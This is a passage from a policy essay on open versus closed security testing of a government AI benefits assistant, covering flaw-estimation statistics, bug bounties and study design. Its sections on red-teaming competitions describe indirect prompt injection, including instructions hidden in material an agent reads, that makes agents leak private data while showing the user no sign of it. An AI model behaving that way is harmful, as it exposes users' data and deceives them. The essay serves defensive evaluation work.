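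An agency can therefore pay outsiders to look for the flaws it cares about most, for example by offering the highest rewards for flaws that expose medical records. But Wang and colleagues compared higher pay with lower pay by counting the flaws reported to Google. They did not compare open with closed testing or measure how many flaws remained, which an agency needs to know to choose between the two.

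### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

Security teams can use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many flaws they have missed. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose an internal team finds 40 flaws in the benefits assistant, outsiders find 30, and 12 are common to both. The outsiders found 12 of the internal team's 40 flaws, or 30 percent. If they also found 30 percent of all the flaws, the estimated total is:

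40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the groups found 58 different flaws (40 + 30 − 12), so 42 are left. The internal team alone would have left 60. If the contractor fixes everything reported, outside testing removes 18 more flaws. If criminals would have found one in ten of those 18 before the internal team did, outside testing prevents them from finding about two.

The estimate is valid only if both groups test the same version of the system. If the outsiders start after the contractor has fixed the flaws the internal team found, they cannot find those flaws again, and the small overlap makes the estimated total too high. Someone must also match duplicates correctly, which is hard for model flaws.

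The groups must also work independently, and no flaw can be easier than the others for both groups to find. The second requirement is usually not met. When both groups find the easy flaws, the overlap is too large and the estimated total is too low.

For example, suppose the assistant has 200 flaws, of which 20 are easy to find and 180 are hard. The internal team finds 80 percent of the easy ones and 13.3 percent of the hard ones, for a total of 16 + 24 = 40. Outsiders find 60 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones, for a total of 12 + 18 = 30. On average, both groups would find the same 9.6 easy flaws and 2.4 hard ones, or 12 in all. The calculation would again give an estimate of 100 flaws with 42 still to be found, but the true number remaining would be 142.

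A test on a real network suggests that flaws do differ this much. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten professionals to test a university network of about 8,000 machines. Together they found 49 different vulnerabilities. Most of the professionals found the same two, but most of the other vulnerabilities were each found by only one or two people.

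No individual found more than 13 of the 49 vulnerabilities, so adding testers helped, even though the university already ran monthly scans. But the researchers recruited and paid these testers, so an agency could get some of the same variety by hiring several testers without opening its system to everyone.

The estimate can also be too high. If the internal team mostly reads source code while outsiders mostly try the website, the two groups may find few of the same flaws even if few remain undiscovered. An agency should therefore treat the 42 as a rough indication and not put it in a contract as a target.

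### Public competitions to attack AI models

Large competitions have shown that outsiders can get every leading AI model they test to misbehave. The security company Gray Swan ran two of the largest with the UK AI Security Institute and AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the first, and Dziemian, Lin and colleagues describe the second.

| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) | Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* |
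|---|---|---|
| Length | About a month | Three weeks |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Simulated scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Participants attacked AI agents (models that can use tools) without knowing which model they faced. In the 2025 competition, an attack succeeded if it made the agent break its rules, for instance by revealing private data. The later competition covered only instructions hidden in material the agent reads, as in the white-text attack. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent also gave the user no sign that anything was wrong.

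About 3 percent of attempts succeeded in each competition, but many of the successes were variations on one idea rather than separate flaws. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. This repetition explains why the 2025 organisers paid less than $3 in prizes per success, while a single browser flaw earned over $1,000.

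In the later competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. This differs from the decline in OpenBSD, but OpenBSD's developers fixed flaws as they went, whereas participants could keep using an attack that worked.

The competitions also show why a large crowd can be useful. The four groups of attacks that worked across the most scenarios came entirely from four of the 464 participants. An agency could not easily have known in advance which four to hire.

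Neither competition measured what open testing adds, because no internal team attacked the same scenarios. The developers had presumably tested these models themselves, so the successful attacks suggest that internal testing had left weaknesses in place. The scenarios were simulations, and participants in the later competition knew more about the agent's task than a real attacker normally would. The benefits assistant's lookup tool might block an attack that succeeded against its model.

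The organisers also did not report how many weaknesses the developers fixed. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against a newer Google model, Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks worked 16 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model resisted these known attacks better, but the competition may not have contributed to the improvement, and participants might have found new attacks that worked better against it.

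The competition's results went mainly to people who could use them for defence. Developers received the attacks on their own models, and the British and American government institutes received the full set. The organisers published only 95 attacks, all against an open-weight model. Testing can therefore be open to the public while the findings stay private. But an agency that rents one of the models would have to ask its developer for the findings.

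#### From competitions to bounties

The competition is now held regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in 2026, including in June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public bounty, sponsored by several AI companies, for attacks on agents as customers use them. Testing agents this way is closer to what an agency needs than testing them in a simulation.

Wang and colleagues note that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have also started AI bounties in recent years. To show that these bounties improve security, the companies would need to publish attackers' success rates before and after their fixes.

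### Whether AI gives internal teams the advantage

AI has greatly increased what an internal team can find, at least in ordinary code. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the company fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in most months of 2025. Its own staff found 271 of the 423 with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, and fixed them in a single release, Firefox 150. Staff found another 111, about a third each with Mythos, other AI models and other techniques, and outsiders reported the remaining 41.

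Outsiders accounted for about 10 percent of the fixes, well below the 24 percent in the 2013 study. But their 41 reports in one month exceeded the usual monthly total from all sources in 2025. Outsiders can use AI too, and Mozilla said their reports had risen significantly.

The surge also shows how many flaws earlier testing had missed. Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old, even though outsiders and automated tools had tested the browser for years. According to PC Gamer, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs that Mythos did. Evidently no such researcher had reported them before Mythos found them.

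Outsiders helped start Mozilla's internal effort. In February 2026, Anthropic used an earlier model to find 22 Firefox vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. After fixing the first of the bugs Anthropic sent, Mozilla built its own system for finding more. Earlier reports from researchers had also led Mozilla to redesign part of the browser instead of fixing similar flaws one at a time. When the AI later tried the same kind of attack, the new design stopped it. An outside report can therefore have effects that a count of fixed bugs does not include.

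Mozilla did not estimate how many of the 41 outside reports its own system would have found later, so its figures do not show how much outsiders still add. Davi Ottenheimer, who runs a security consultancy, criticised Mozilla for not comparing Mythos openly with other tools. According to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026), he used two cheaper models to find eight vulnerabilities in two minutes for 75 cents. Mythos had also found two of the eight.

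A sample of eight is tiny, but it suggests that if everyone uses similar models, internal teams, outsiders and criminals may find more of the same flaws. Outsiders would add less to good internal testing, and each unfixed flaw would be more dangerous. Capture-recapture would also be less reliable, because two groups using the same model would miss the same flaws and underestimate how many remained.

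#### Automated tests of AI models

Automation has also made attacks on models fast. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system that ran 7,727 trials against Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours, with a success rate of about 85 percent. At that speed, the system would need four and a half days to match the number of attempts in the 2026 competition.

The system attacked a different model than the competition's participants did, with different goals and a different way of judging success, so its 85 percent does not mean that it is better than they were. Their success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent, depending on the model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns about such comparisons and also regards manual testing as critical for finding new kinds of attack.

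*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) similarly reports that automation broadens coverage but lacks the understanding of context needed to recognise some real harms. A script can easily detect another claimant's name in an answer, but it may miss that an answer about appeals would mislead someone who has just left hospital.

In 2025, Lin and colleagues compared AI systems with ten professionals on a university network. Their best system found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall, ahead of nine of the professionals. One version cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. The system submitted more false reports than the professionals and struggled with graphical interfaces. Models have improved considerably since then.

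For the benefits assistant, AI probably narrows the outsiders' advantage most in the contractor's own code. Unlike Firefox's source code, which anyone can read, the lookup tool's is available only to the contractor and those it chooses. AI helps less if the contractor has forgotten that a system exists or does not want to look for flaws. The contractor also still has to fix the flaws it finds, and a small one could not match Mozilla's effort, to which more than 100 people contributed code.

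### The case for closed testing

Internal testers, unlike outsiders, can read the code, check the logs and ask the engineer who wrote the lookup tool why it accepts any claim number. They can also test the assistant before launch, when it holds no claimants' files. A manager can assign someone to every part of the system, including the dull parts that an unpaid researcher might skip.

Closed internal testing also makes leaks like that of the PHP flaws in October 2026 less likely, because fewer people know about an unfixed flaw. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who are slow to update. It can also do this with outsiders' reports, but it cannot stop an outsider from publishing first.

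Closed testing is also easier to supervise. When Lin and colleagues tested AI agents on the university's network, a researcher watched the agents constantly and could stop them, while IT staff monitored the systems. An agency cannot watch every outsider who uses an AI agent to test its benefits portal.

These are good reasons to test internally first but weaker reasons to test only internally, because a contractor can also withhold an embarrassing finding from the agency, limit the scope to parts it expects to pass, or choose testers who think alike.

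The choice should depend on how many new flaws each option finds for the same money. Suppose the agency has already paid for an internal team that found 40 flaws. A second hired team finds 30, but only six are new because it uses the same tools as the first. Outside testers also find 30, of which 18 are new. The outside testers are better value unless they cost more than three times as much as the second team, including triage. If better AI tools let the second team find 15 new flaws, the outside testers' advantage nearly disappears.

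### A study that would isolate a clause's effect

Agencies could measure the effect of a disclosure clause by adopting it at different times and having one team test all their systems before and after. For example, researchers could randomly assign 60 agencies that use similar AI assistants to three groups of 20, which would open their systems to outside testers one year apart. Agencies still waiting would spend as much on extra internal testing as the others spend on outside testing, so that the study measures the effect of openness rather than of a larger budget.

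The test team attacks every assistant at the start and after each year, for the same number of hours. It does not know which assistants are open. It counts separate exploitable vulnerabilities, grouped by the repair they need, so that 50 versions of the white-text attack count once. The results might look like this:

| Average exploitable vulnerabilities found | At the start | After 12 months | After 24 months |
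|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1, opens at the start | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Wave 2, opens after 12 months | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Wave 3, opens after 24 months | 11 | 9 | 8 |

In the first year, wave 1 falls by five. It would be wrong to credit the clause with all five, because the closed systems also improve, by two each. A difference-in-differences calculation subtracts that general improvement:

(5 − 10) − (7 − 9) = −5 − (−2) = −3

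The clause therefore leaves three fewer exploitable vulnerabilities per assistant than closed testing alone. Comparing waves 1 and 2 only after a year would show a difference of two, because wave 1 started with more vulnerabilities.

In the second year, researchers should compare wave 2 with wave 3, which is still closed. Wave 2 falls by four and wave 3 by one, which again gives an effect of three. Comparing wave 2 with wave 1 would wrongly give an effect of only one, because wave 1 is still improving because of the clause and falls by three.

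The calculation assumes that, without the clause, all the waves would have improved at the same rate. Random assignment makes this reasonable, but the waves could still differ by chance. If the yearly change in each assistant's count had a standard deviation of four, the 95 percent confidence interval for the first-year effect would be roughly one to five fewer vulnerabilities.

Shared suppliers are a bigger problem because if an outsider reports a flaw in one agency's assistant and the contractor fixes it for every customer, agencies with closed testing benefit too, and the study underestimates the clause's effect. Researchers should therefore put all of a contractor's customers in the same wave, which would require more agencies for the same precision. They should also record model changes, since one developer may supply several contractors.

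The test team cannot ethically keep a dangerous flaw secret for a year to protect the experiment. It should report what it finds to every contractor in the same way, whichever wave the agency is in. The contractors' repairs would lower the counts in all three waves and leave outsiders somewhat less to find, so the measured effect would probably be smaller than the true effect.
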